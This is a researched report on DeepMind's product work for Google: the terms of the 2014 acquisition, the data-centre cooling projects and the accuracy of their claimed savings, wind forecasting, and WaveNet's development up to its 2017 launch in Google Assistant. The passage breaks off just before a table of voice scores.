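# DeepMind's product work for Google before and after ChatGPT

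## DeepMind's mission and the terms on which Google bought it, 2010–2014

DeepMind is an artificial-intelligence laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 to build a machine with general intelligence. Google bought it in January 2014, when it was still a research lab with no product on the market. Over the next decade its researchers also worked on Google's products and operations, including data-centre cooling, synthetic voices and Android features. In April 2023 Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its own deep-learning team, to form Google DeepMind. The merged unit's main task is developing Gemini, Google's family of large AI models, which also gives its name to Google's chatbot app.

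People dispute how much of this work Google required and whether it came at the expense of DeepMind's original aim. The answers depend partly on what the two companies agreed in 2014, and most of that agreement is still private.

### The mission

Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he studied memory and imagination. There he met Legg, a New Zealander who shared his interest in general intelligence. Suleyman was a friend from Hassabis's youth. Hodson dates DeepMind's founding to 15 November 2010 in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an article for The Economist's magazine *1843*.

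Three months earlier, Hassabis had given a talk in San Francisco on how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. AI systems of the time did single jobs, such as labelling photographs or translating text. Hassabis said researchers had taken two wrong approaches to AGI. Some tried to write down all the rules of thought by hand, but he believed the mind was too subtle for that. Others tried to copy the brain's physical wiring, which he compared to studying a spreadsheet program by inspecting a computer's transistors. He proposed borrowing the brain's general methods instead, such as replaying experiences during sleep to learn from them.

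DeepMind's business plan was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis said that "solve intelligence" meant building AGI, ideally while gaining a better understanding of the human mind. By "everything else" he had mainly meant the big open questions in science and medicine. He said the venture capitalists who heard this pitch in 2010 "were quite confused".

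The investors' confusion is understandable, since they normally want to know what a company will sell, to whom, and when. DeepMind's founders did not expect to finish their invention soon, and naming one product would have misdescribed their plan because they expected the invention to be useful for almost anything. Hassabis has recalled that when investors asked what his product was, he found the question "prosaic" and answered that it was the most important thing of all time. The lab needed people who would invest "because they just think it's really cool", according to a line from *The Thinking Game*, a 2024 documentary about the lab, reproduced in Deciphr AI's notes on the film. Peter Thiel, the Silicon Valley investor who funded the conference where Hassabis spoke, was one such backer. He put in £1.4 million of the first £2 million, by Hodson's account.

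The founders did have some commercial ideas. Hodson reports that Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* (2014) listed simulations, e-commerce and games as the first uses of the technology. But that list is vague and matches the wording of the company's one-page website, so it is poor evidence of a working business.

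The lab did have a program, called DQN, that taught itself to play 1970s Atari video games. It received only the score and the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen. A neural network learned to pick out patterns in the picture, while reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward) taught the program which moves tended to raise the score. Hassabis said at Stanford that for months it could not win a point at Pong. By the end of 2013 it was beating people at several games, and this work reportedly drew Google's attention.

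### The sale

Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014 and has never disclosed the price. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) gave a figure of $400 million, citing Re/code, the technology site that broke the story. A day later, *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (AFP, 2014) gave a range of $400 million to $500 million, and Mobile Marketing Magazine reported more than $500 million. Five years later, Hodson gave $600 million, and the highest figure in circulation is about $650 million. There is some reason to prefer the later figures, because the reporters had more time and better access, but all of them rely on unnamed sources. Any of these prices was very high for a company with about fifty staff and no product.

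Re/code's sources called the deal largely a purchase of talent and said that Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, led it himself. If they were right, the purchase is equally consistent with a deal for long-term research and with a plan to put DeepMind's people to work on Google's own problems.

Hassabis gives computing power as his main reason for selling. He told Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) that the founders knew they were "sort of underselling", but that he cared more about the mission than the money and thought Google's computers would speed it up. Fortune adds that he turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook. In 2019, Hodson had already listed computing power and cash among the attractions of the deal, which makes it less likely that Hassabis's explanation is hindsight from 2026, when everyone in the industry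 knew how much computing power AI needs.

Accounts differ on whether DeepMind had to sell. Hodson writes that it had plenty of cash, while others describe a sale that helped the lab survive. Both may be true, because enough money to employ fifty researchers would not have paid for much of the computing the founders thought AGI would take. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, emphasises Google's profits. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* summarises his view that a rich parent company let DeepMind's scientists do speculative research with less worry about revenue.

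In the 2024 documentary, Hassabis said the sale had let the lab join Google and still run independently in London, "not deal with products, do pure research".

That sentence can be read in more than one way. Google may have promised never to ask for product work, or it may only have been in no hurry for it, and the founders mistook this for a settled arrangement. Hassabis was also speaking ten years after the event, in a film that the company sponsored. The lab did some work on products even in its early years under Google, when Hassabis himself set up an applied division to find uses for DeepMind's research at Google and elsewhere. The most defensible reading is that DeepMind's funding in 2014 did not depend on product work. Hodson's verdict from 2019, that Google had so far "not interfered much", supports this reading.

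### What is on record and what is hearsay

Neither side has published the purchase contract. Google publicly confirmed that the deal had gone ahead and refused to say more.

*DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, the company's entry in the British register at Companies House, lists every director it has had. Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and the three other directors, two of them investors, all resigned on 24 January 2014, two days before news of the purchase came out. Three new directors replaced them the same day: a lawyer who gave Google's California headquarters as his address, a corporate director with an address in Dublin, and a London solicitor. The lawyer from California is still a director.

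This is ordinary practice when a large company buys a small one, and it does not show that Google took over the daily running of the lab, which Hassabis continued to lead. But British law gives a company's directors the power to manage it, so after that day the founders ran DeepMind because Google let them. Any stronger protection would have to come from a contract.

A person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that DeepMind and Google signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" in the year before the sale, and that it gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind might create. A second source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the panel. Hodson also describes an arrangement that stopped Google from taking control of the lab's intellectual property on its own. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement. News reports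 in January 2014 had already mentioned that Google would set up an ethics board, so the evidence that some such body existed is fairly strong. The evidence for its powers is much weaker because Hodson relies on a single anonymous source for them.

| Term of the 2014 deal | Basis |
|---|---|
| Google bought the company | Google's own confirmation |
| The founders left the legal board | Companies House |
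| The price | Press reports, from $400 million to about $650 million |
| An ethics board would control any AGI | Anonymous sources, mainly in Hodson |
| The lab would do research and leave products alone | Hassabis, ten years later |

Even if Hodson's source was right in every detail, the agreement he describes concerned AGI, a technology that did not exist. It was the best-reported protection in the deal, but it would have done little to keep Google from asking DeepMind for a more natural computer voice or a longer-lasting phone battery. The founders' freedom from product work therefore seems to have depended on goodwill and on terms that no outsider has seen. They later spent years trying to win more independence.

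### A second lab in the same company

When Google bought DeepMind, it already had an in-house deep-learning research team, Google Brain, founded in 2011 and based in the United States. Patel writes in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* that Google then ran DeepMind as a separate company while keeping its own AI team.

Product managers at Google who wanted help from AI researchers could go to Google Brain, which made it easier for Google to leave DeepMind alone. When DeepMind did work on a product, the choice of lab therefore needs explaining. DeepMind may have had the better method, or it may have wanted the job. Google kept the two labs separate until it merged them in 2023.

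### How an owner gets product work out of a lab

In this report, product work means research, engineering or support meant to improve something Google sells, runs or gives to its users. General-intelligence research means work that people choose because they expect it to advance AGI, whether or not any product needs it. One project can be both. For example, a method invented in pursuit of AGI may improve a phone, and the engineering that gets it into the phone is still product work.

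An owner can simply ask its lab for help, either through a product team that brings the lab a problem or through a senior executive who raises it with the lab's head. These requests rarely leave a public record, so outsiders mostly learn of them when someone involved describes them later, usually after a success.

DeepMind Technologies Limited is a separate company that bills other parts of Alphabet, the holding company Google created above itself in 2015. This internal revenue appears in its published accounts. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 describes all of the company's turnover as payment for research and development services to the rest of the group, and does not divide it by product. The accounts therefore do not show how much Alphabet paid for product work, since the same sum could pay for a new feature in Maps or a decade of work on AGI.

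Google's control of resources may matter more than any invoice. The same directors rely on a written assurance from Google that it will support the company for at least another twelve months. Chips are scarcer than cash, and Google divides the AI chips it designs, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), among model training, research, its products and its cloud customers. Hassabis told Fortune that even Google did not have enough computing power for two frontier projects, which was one reason for merging the labs. He had sold DeepMind largely to get access to Google's computers, and needing them gave Google a hold over the lab. Google can change what researchers work on by deciding which projects get chips, without giving any orders.

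Google also chooses who runs DeepMind. If it appoints leaders who want to release products, it has little need to press them afterwards. It can also move teams in and out of the lab. In late 2018 Google's new health division took over the group behind Streams, DeepMind's app for hospitals. The merger with Google Brain brought in far more people. Such moves are simple on paper, at least now, because other Alphabet companies employ DeepMind's entire workforce, according to its directors in 2024.

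None of this shows that Google demanded any particular piece of work. DeepMind had its own reasons to offer it. A lab funded by its parent company benefits from being seen as useful, and Hodson describes DeepMind's publicity as partly a way of "managing up". One Google employee told him that DeepMind talked up its data-centre work in order to "claim some value added within Alphabet". That is one person's view, and an unfriendly one, but it suggests that DeepMind was promoting the work to an indifferent owner rather than responding to a demand.

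When a lab depends on its owner, even its offers to do product work are not entirely voluntary. Researchers may volunteer because they find the problem interesting or because they fear for next year's budget, and the published result looks the same in both cases. Establishing whether Google demanded the work therefore means finding out, for each project, who proposed it, who paid for it and whether DeepMind could have refused.

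## Cooling Google's data centres, 2014–2018

DeepMind's best-known early work for Google was on data centre cooling. In July 2016 the companies announced that DeepMind's machine learning had cut the energy Google spent on cooling by up to 40%. They also gave a figure of 15%, which much of the press misread. Google's engineers had started the project two years before DeepMind joined it.

### Why fixed rules fall short

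Servers turn almost all of their electricity into heat. Water carries the heat out of the building, and cooling towers release it by evaporating some of the water. When the outside air is too warm or damp for the towers to cool the water enough, chillers, which work like very large refrigerators, provide the remaining cooling. Engineers normally run such a plant with rules written in advance, such as starting another chiller when the water passes a certain temperature. Operators adjust the settings by hand when the rules work poorly.

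The best setting for one machine depends on how the others are running. Jim Gao, a mechanical engineer on Google's data-centre team, described some of these effects in *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization* (2014). A fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so two cooling towers at half speed need about a quarter of the power of one at full speed (2 × ½³ = ¼), and running more towers at lower speeds saves energy. Chillers lose efficiency when lightly loaded, so running more of them can waste energy. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues plotted the energy use of one and two chillers at a commercial site. Two chillers used more energy than one when the site needed 200 tons of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts), and less when it needed 800.

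A rule about how many chillers to run has to account for the load, the weather, the pumps and the towers, which together produce too many combinations for a person to work through. In *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Gao gave the example of ten machines with ten settings each, which an operator could run in ten billion ways. A real plant has more machines and more settings, and its pipes corrode. Plants also differ from one another, so rules tuned at one site may not suit another.

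### Google's models before DeepMind

Gao took an online course in machine learning in 2013 and began applying it to the readings that Google's data centres were already collecting. Joe Kava, who ran the data centres, described the effort in *Better data centers through machine learning* (2014) as a "20 percent project", Google's name for work outside an engineer's official job.

Gao's aim was to predict power usage effectiveness, or PUE, the industry's usual measure of a data centre's efficiency:

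PUE = total energy used by the building ÷ energy used by its computing equipment

A PUE of 1 would mean that all energy went into computing. Anything above 1 is overhead from cooling, electrical losses and other supporting equipment. The average across Google's data centres had fallen from 1.21 in 2008 to 1.12 in 2013, but improvement was slowing because Google had already made the easy changes.

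Gao trained a neural network on about two years of readings from one data centre, taken every five minutes. It had 19 inputs, including the computing load, the number of pumps, towers and chillers running, and the weather. Its predictions of PUE were off by 0.004 on average, which Kava presented as 99.6% accuracy. That figure is generous because PUE cannot fall below 1, so even a crude guess is fairly close in percentage terms. At a PUE of 1.1, an error of 0.004 is 4% of the overhead. Gao also shuffled the readings before setting some aside for testing, so many of the test readings were taken within minutes of ones the network had trained on.

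Still, the predictions were good enough to use. When Google had to move about 40% of one site's traffic elsewhere during electrical work, Gao's team used the model and local experience to pick new cooling settings, which lowered PUE by about 0.02. The model did not control anything. It gave engineers advice, and at a conference in late 2014 Gao and Kava said that this advice had cut cooling energy by 8% to 25%, with an average of 15%, as O'Hara (2014) reported in *Google's Focus on Performance improves Data Center PUE 8 - 25%*. (This 15% is a share of cooling energy and is unrelated to the 15% that Google announced in 2016.)

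### The 2016 system: advice to operators

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Gao watched the match from California in the middle of the night, then emailed DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman with the subject line "Reinforcement learning plus data centers equals awesome?" He told Sequoia Capital that Suleyman arrived at Google's headquarters with a team two weeks later. Gao's pitch was that running a data centre resembles a game, with a score to improve, controls to move and limits to respect. He gave this account years later, while heading a company that sells similar systems, but the dates fit. By his account, the idea came from a Google engineer who wanted DeepMind's help, and no executive had ordered it.

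Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, set out how the resulting system worked:

1. The team took the stored readings of thousands of sensors, covering temperatures, power, pump speeds and settings.
2. They trained an ensemble of neural networks, several networks doing the same job, to predict the data centre's average future PUE.
3. They trained two more ensembles to predict temperature and pressure over the next hour.
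4. The system looked for actions that should lower PUE, and used the temperature and pressure forecasts to check that those actions would not break any operating limit.
5. Operators received the recommendations and decided whether to carry them out.

Suleyman said in a talk, reported by the trade publication The Energyst, that the team had reduced some 1,200 measurements to about 120. But Hassabis told Bloomberg that the system "controls about 120 variables", including fans and windows, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Google Cuts Its Giant Electricity Bill With DeepMind-Powered AI* (2016). "Controls" was too strong for 2016, since people were still making the changes by hand.

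Gao remembers sitting with plant operators in Iowa, looking at some of the system's recommendations and thinking it had learned the wrong thing. They tried the settings anyway, and energy use dropped. Suleyman listed three lessons: run more equipment at lower power, send less water through the chillers, and move the cooling load around the plant as conditions change. The first was less new than he made it sound, because Gao had already reported in a 2014 paper that sharing the load among more cooling towers saved energy.

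### What the 40% and the 15% refer to

Evans and Gao wrote that a 40% reduction in cooling energy "equates to a 15 percent reduction in overall PUE overhead". The 15% applies only to the overhead, not to the data centre's total energy use. A data centre with a PUE of 1.12, Google's average in 2013, uses 12 units of energy on overhead for every 100 that go into computing.

- Cutting the overhead by 15% takes it from 12 units to 10.2, and gives a PUE of about 1.10.
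- Cutting PUE itself by 15% would give 1.12 × 0.85 = 0.95. The whole building would then use less energy than the computers inside it, which is impossible.

On the correct reading, the saving was 1.8 units out of 112, or about 1.6% of the site's electricity. This also implies that cooling made up a little over a third of the overhead (15% ÷ 40% = 37.5%), and electrical losses and other equipment made up the rest.

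Many reports gave a figure far larger than 1.6%. Data Center Knowledge repeated Bloomberg's claim of a 15% improvement in PUE. Business Insider (2016) wrote that the system cut data centres' overall electricity consumption by 15%. DeepMind may have encouraged the mistake, since Priestley reports in *Google uses DeepMind AI for Autonomous Data Centre Cooling* that Suleyman projected a 15% reduction in the entire fleet's annual energy use. Data Centre Magazine was still reporting the 15% PUE improvement in 2026.

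The 40% figure also needs some care. Evans and Gao give it as "up to 40 percent" near the start of their post and as a consistent 40% later on. They tested the system by switching its recommendations on and off at a live data centre, and published a graph of one typical day in which PUE fell sharply and then jumped back. Comparing a site with itself is sensible, and such a large jump is hard to attribute to chance. But a single day provides little evidence of how the system performs over a year of changing weather, and Gao has said that the pilot covered only a couple of data centres.

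It is also unclear how much of the 40% saving came from DeepMind's work. Google's earlier models had reportedly saved 15% on average. Evans and Gao do not say how the plant ran when DeepMind's recommendations were switched off. If it returned to its ordinary rules, the 40% includes whatever Gao could already have saved without DeepMind.

Google's average fleet-wide PUE stayed at or below 1.12 up to 2018 (Google, 2019). In early 2020 Urs Hölzle, who ran Google's technical infrastructure, gave an average of 1.10 for 2019 and named the AI system as one of several causes (SiliconANGLE, 2020). All the improvements combined therefore lowered PUE by about 0.02 in six years, roughly what the worked example predicts for DeepMind's system alone. These averages are consistent with the system being useful in many of Google's data centres, but they do not show how much of the fall it caused. The current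 figure is 1.09, according to Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*.

### The 2018 system: direct control

Operators liked the savings, but Gao said they were tired of checking their email every fifteen minutes or so for instructions. They asked whether the software could make the changes itself, and Suleyman and Kava agreed to try. Nobody on the team knew whether they could safely run such heavy machinery from a remote computer. Gao described standing beside a chiller the size of a bus as it started with a roar after a colleague typed a few lines on a laptop.

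*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the finished system. Every five minutes, the system collected a snapshot from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded actions that broke a safety limit or whose effects it could not predict with confidence. It sent the most efficient remaining action to the data centre, where a local control system checked the instruction against its own limits before carrying it out.

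That double check was one of eight safety mechanisms. Others monitored the plant continuously and returned it to a neutral state if the AI broke a limit. Operators could exit AI control at any time, and the old hand-written rules would then take over. The team also restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than the plant could tolerate, even though this reduced the savings.

Gamble and Gao reported that cooling efficiency was 12% better than before AI control when autonomous control began, and about 30% better after nine months. They measured efficiency in kilowatts per ton, the power needed for each unit of cooling. DeepMind's later website summary, *Scientific advances, real world benefits*, also used the 30% figure.

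This is weaker evidence than the on-and-off test of 2016, although it covers a longer period. A comparison with the past also reflects new equipment, repairs and different weather, and Gamble and Gao do not say whether they adjusted for any of these. They credit the rise from 12% to 30% to the growing stock of training data. Some of the rise may have been seasonal, since their graph starts in September and one operator they quote was especially impressed by how the system took advantage of cold winter conditions.

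Outsiders could not settle such questions because the details were never published. In 2016 Evans and Gao promised a publication explaining the method, but Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2* (2018) noted that much of Google's data remained unpublished. The number of sites is also unclear. Business Insider reported a plan to cover all 16 of Google's data centres by the end of 2016, but in 2018 Gamble and Gao wrote only of "multiple" data centres.

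### The trials in commercial buildings

The best public evidence for this kind of system comes from tests outside Google's data centres. Suleyman already hoped in 2016 to offer the technology to other companies. DeepMind and Google later tested a version with Trane, a maker of cooling equipment and building controls, at a university campus and at a complex containing shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Luo and colleagues, who published the results, say their core algorithm was similar to the one in Google's data centres.

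Their system, BCOOLER, read 50 measurements every five minutes and controlled 12 settings. It evaluated up to 100,000 combinations of settings at a time and threw out those likely to break any of 24 limits on the plant's behaviour. It normally picked the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty where its networks' predictions differed. It occasionally tried a less certain combination to gather new information. The team retrained the networks each day on all the data collected so far.

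The trial design was much stricter than anything published about the data centres. BCOOLER and Trane's conventional controller alternated daily for three months at each site. The researchers ignored the first two hours after every handover, so that water chilled under one controller would not affect the other's results. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex.

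Those savings are well below 30% or 40%, but this does not prove that the data-centre claims were inflated. Trane had tuned its own controller before the trials, which made it harder to beat. Demand also varies more in a commercial building, where people come and go, than in a data centre. On the other hand, both trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, and BCOOLER saved least when it was hot and demand was high, so a full summer might have lowered its average.

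Much of the work in the trials was specific to cooling, which matters in judging how far this was general-intelligence research. In 2016 Evans and Gao had called for "a general intelligence framework" that could cope with any data centre, and Hassabis likened the technique to DeepMind's Atari program. At first the networks made no use of the controls and predicted energy use from conditions such as the weather. To fix this, the team selected inputs by hand and wrote tests based on what cooling engineers expected to happen. They also replaced the networks' choice of how many chillers to run with a hand-written rule. Luo and colleagues concluded that no off-the-shelf reinforcement-learning algorithm would work without such changes.

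Whether the data-centre system used reinforcement learning is in some doubt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes the Trane trials as an example but leaves out Google's data centres for lack of a primary source. The paper by Luo and colleagues partly fills that gap. But their method, which predicts the result of each action and chooses the best, is close to older forms of predictive control, so the reinforcement-learning label matters less than it seems. Google could evidently do such work without DeepMind. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Google, describes a separate learning system that managed temperature and airflow on a server floor.

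### Wind-power forecasts

In 2018 DeepMind and Google also began using a neural network to forecast the output of 700 megawatts of wind farms in the central United States, 36 hours ahead. The farms could then promise the grid a set amount of power for each hour of the following day, and grids often pay more for power they can schedule. Witherspoon and Fadrhonc (2019), in *Machine learning can boost the value of wind energy*, report that this raised the value of the electricity by roughly 20% compared with making no promises. An ordinary weather forecast would presumably have captured part of that gain.

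### The money and the people

Google has never published the savings from the cooling work. Suleyman could not give Business Insider a dollar figure in 2016, and Kava said in 2018 only that the system could save millions. Bloomberg suggested that the work had recouped part of what Google paid for DeepMind, and said a hypothetical 10% cut in data-centre power could save hundreds of millions of dollars over several years.

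The figures in that same story imply a smaller saving. Google used about 4.4 million megawatt-hours of electricity in 2014, and American companies typically paid $25 to $40 per megawatt-hour, so its bill would have been roughly $110 million to $176 million. Saving 1.6%, as in the worked example, would come to between $1.8 million and $2.8 million a year, even if every data centre had the system and all of Google's electricity went to data centres. At that rate Google would have needed more than a century to recover the price of DeepMind. Its consumption has grown a great deal since, and Gao speaks of electricity costs in the billions, but the saving would still be only about $16 million per billion dollars spent, which would be a good return on a small team but would not justify buying an AI laboratory.

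The team seems to have been small, though DeepMind has not published its size. Evans of DeepMind and Gao of Google wrote the 2016 announcement. By 2018 Gao had moved to DeepMind, where he led a group called DeepMind Energy. Google's copy of that year's post lists two authors from DeepMind and one from Google. The paper on the Trane trials has 36 authors, of whom 14 worked at DeepMind, 13 at Google and 9 at Trane. Authorship is a poor guide to working hours, since some authors may have spent years on the project and others a few weeks.

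Veda Panneershelvam, an engineer on AlphaGo, was looking for his next project after the match in Seoul, and Gao persuaded him to work on data centres. The two eventually left to found Phaidra, which sells AI control systems for industrial plants. Gao told Sequoia Capital that DeepMind's technology was extraordinary but would have little effect on the world until someone turned it into a product, which he reckoned was a hundred or a thousand times more work.

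## WaveNet's path from research paper to Google Assistant, 2016–2018

WaveNet is a neural network that generates sound, especially speech, in tiny steps. DeepMind published it in September 2016, two months after announcing its data-centre results. Just over a year later, a much faster version began supplying voices for Google Assistant, Google's voice-operated helper on phones and smart speakers. WaveNet grew out of DeepMind's own research on generating images, unlike the cooling project, which started from a problem that a Google engineer brought to DeepMind. WaveNet's history is also easier to check than the cooling project's, because the researchers published both the original method and the one that made it usable.

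### Speech synthesis before WaveNet

A text-to-speech system first analyses the text to work out which speech sounds it needs, which syllables to stress and how long each sound should last, then turns this plan into audio. In 2016, most systems produced the audio by concatenative synthesis. An actor read aloud for many hours, engineers cut the recordings into short fragments, and software joined the fragments into new sentences. The result could sound unnatural, and giving the voice a new emotion or emphasis meant recording a new database.

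Parametric synthesis uses a statistical model instead of stored recordings. The model predicts a compact description of the voice, typically every five milliseconds, and a program called a vocoder turns that description into sound. These voices took up little space and were easy to alter, but they often sounded muffled and contained artificial noises. In *WaveNet* (2016), the paper that introduced the new method, van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues attributed the noises to the vocoder and the muffling to statistical models that were inaccurate or smoothed away detail.

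### Predicting the waveform

Digital audio is a list of numbers, called samples, that trace the shape of a sound wave. The first WaveNet worked with 16,000 samples per second. It had no vocoder and predicted the samples themselves, using a rule of probability that splits a long sequence into single steps:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The left-hand side is the probability of the whole waveform. Each factor on the right is the probability of one sample given all the samples before it. A network that can estimate each of these factors can generate a complete waveform by drawing a first sample, using it to predict the second, and so on.

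Researchers had usually avoided raw audio because the sequences are so long. But earlier in 2016, DeepMind had built networks that generated images one pixel at a time. Van den Oord and Dieleman (2016) wrote in the blog post announcing WaveNet that this success inspired the team to try generating audio one sample at a time. To simplify the problem, the team cut the number of possible values for each sample from the usual 65,536 to 256, with finer steps for quiet sounds than for loud ones. The network gave a probability to each value.

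The network also needed to take in enough earlier sound to make a good prediction. WaveNet is built from convolutional layers, which slide a small filter along the sequence and combine a few values at a time. The convolutions are *causal*, meaning they use only present and past values. If the filter combines two neighbouring values, each layer adds one sample of context, so a network would need 1,023 layers to take in 1,024 samples.

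WaveNet gets there in ten layers by spacing out the values that each filter combines, which is called *dilation*. The first layer combines values one step apart, the second two steps apart, the third four, and so on up to 512. With a filter of width two, each layer extends the context by its own dilation:

- 1 + (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 1 + 1,023 = 1,024 samples
- 1,024 ÷ 16,000 samples per second = 0.064 seconds

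So one stack takes in 64 milliseconds of sound. This is probably shorter than a typical speech sound, since the researchers estimated that 300 milliseconds covers only two or three. They repeated the stack to lengthen the context, which reached 240 milliseconds in their text-to-speech model. The equation above refers to all earlier samples, but the network could use only those within this window.

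Without any text to follow, WaveNet produced a smooth babble of word-like sounds, including breathing and mouth noises. To make it read a sentence, the researchers supplied a description of the speech sounds in the text, with timings predicted by a separate model. Even then it sometimes stressed the wrong words, because it used only about a quarter of a second of preceding audio, which is too short to follow the rise and fall of a whole sentence. Adding pitch predictions from another model solved this. WaveNet therefore replaced the last stage of a conventional speech system and still relied on the earlier ones.

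### The 2016 listening tests

The team trained WaveNet on the recordings Google had used to build its own voices, 24.6 hours of US English and 34.8 hours of Mandarin. Paid native speakers then rated the naturalness of sentences that were not in the training data, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which system had produced them. The average rating is called a mean opinion score.

| Speech | US English | Mandarin |
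|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| Concatenative | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Human | 4.55 | 4.21 |

WaveNet closed 51% of the gap between the best older system and human speech in English, and 69% in Mandarin. The comparison was reasonably fair, since all the systems used the same recordings and the same descriptions of the text.

The team also played listeners pairs of samples and asked which they preferred. In English, 49% of answers favoured WaveNet and 20% the concatenative voice, while the rest expressed no preference. In Mandarin, WaveNet beat the parametric voice by 29% to 13%, but most answers expressed no preference. Without pitch predictions from a separate model, WaveNet did no better than the parametric voice in Mandarin, where pitch distinguishes one word from another.

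### Why the first version could not be a product

Training a WaveNet is fast because the whole recording already exists. The network can predict every sample at once, each from the real samples before it, and modern chips handle such parallel calculations very well. When generating speech, the network cannot start on the second sample until it has produced the first, so most of the chip's capacity goes unused.

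*Parallel WaveNet* (van den Oord, Li and colleagues, 2017) reported that the original design produced 172 samples per second on an Nvidia P100, a powerful data-centre chip of the time. High-quality speech needs 24,000, so the chip would take about 140 seconds to produce one second of speech. That might be fast enough for an audiobook, but a voice assistant has to answer straight away. Other researchers had already built a WaveNet that ran in real time, but only by shrinking the network so much that the quality suffered badly. When WaveNet was first announced, Fortune (2016) reported that it needed a great deal of computing power and had no real-world use yet.

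*WaveNet*, a retrospective on Google DeepMind's website, describes early versions as even slower, taking hours to generate each second of audio. It also reports a thousandfold speed-up to 50 milliseconds, which implies a starting point of only 50 seconds. The "hours" may refer to the earliest experiments, but the published measurement is the better guide.

### Parallel WaveNet

The solution was a second network that does not need its own earlier output. This network, called the student, starts with a list of random numbers, one for each sample of the finished sound. It stretches and shifts each number by amounts that depend on the earlier random numbers:

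xₜ = zₜ × s(z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) + m(z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is a sample of the finished sound, zₜ is the random number in the same position, and the network computes the scale s and the shift m. No x appears on the right-hand side, and all the random numbers are available from the start, so the student can calculate all the samples at the same time. The design, called an inverse autoregressive flow, came from earlier research. The team chained several of these networks together, which raised the listening score from 4.21 to 4.41.

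The drawback is that such a network is very slow to train on recordings. It would have to work out, one sample after another, which random numbers could have produced each recording. The team avoided this by using an ordinary, fully trained WaveNet as a teacher:

1. The student turns random numbers and a description of the text into a waveform.
2. The teacher calculates how probable each sample is, given the samples before it. It can do this for the whole waveform at once, because the waveform now exists.
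3. The training program adjusts the student to bring its output closer to what the teacher would produce. The teacher stays fixed.

The researchers called this probability density distillation. It minimises a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

difference = H(student, teacher) − H(student)

The first term is small when the teacher gives the student's output a high probability. The second term, the student's entropy, measures how varied its output is, and subtracting it rewards variety. Without that reward, training would push the student towards the single most probable waveform, which is almost silent. In a steady hiss, for example, each sample is a random number centred on zero, so zero is the most likely value at every step, and a waveform made only of zeros is silent.

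This was still not enough to produce good speech, so the team added three corrections. The first compared the student's loudness at different frequencies with that of real speech, because otherwise the student whispered. The second penalised bad pronunciation, using a separate network that recognised speech sounds. The third made the speech less noisy by penalising audio to which the teacher assigned a high probability whatever the text said. With only the loudness correction, listeners preferred the student to a concatenative voice by 60% to 15%. Adding the pronunciation correction widened the margin to 66% to 10%. The noise correction barely changed the preferences, since most listeners paid no attention to such noise, but the team considered it important for a finished product.

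### How much faster and how much better

The student generated more than 500,000 samples per second on the same type of chip, over 20 times faster than real time. That is nearly 3,000 times as fast as 172 samples per second, a speed-up that van den Oord and colleagues report as more than a thousandfold.

The size of the speed-up depends on the starting point. In *Efficient Neural Audio Synthesis* (2018), Kalchbrenner, Elsen and colleagues wrote special code that ran the original WaveNet design at about 8,000 samples per second on a P100. The student was only about 60 times faster than that, although special code might have sped it up too. Even with the special code, the original design ran at only a third of real time, which was too slow for live speech.

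To improve the sound, the team also raised the rate from 16,000 to 24,000 samples per second and the resolution of each sample from 8 to 16 bits, the resolution used on compact discs. In listening tests, the slow teacher model and the fast student model both scored 4.41, against 4.19 for a concatenative voice, so the extra speed caused no loss of quality that listeners could detect.

Van den Oord and colleagues attribute the rise in WaveNet's score from 4.21 in 2016 to 4.41 entirely to the better audio format. This is doubtful, because the training recordings also grew from about 25 hours to 65. The concatenative voice improved even more between the two papers, from 3.86 to 4.19, so WaveNet's lead shrank from 0.35 to 0.22. Scores from separate tests are only roughly comparable, but better recordings seem to have helped the older concatenative method at least as much as WaveNet.

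### Launch in Google Assistant and Google Cloud

On 4 October 2017 DeepMind announced that WaveNet was generating the Assistant's US English and Japanese voices on all platforms. Van den Oord and Walters (2017) wrote in *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant* that WaveNet was the first product to run on Google's latest TPU cloud infrastructure. Google was bringing out new speakers and the Pixel 2 phone at the time, and Meyer (2017) wrote in Fortune that readers might already have noticed the difference (*Here’s Why Google’s Assistant Sounds More Realistic Than Ever Before*).

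The announcement included scores for each of the new voices:

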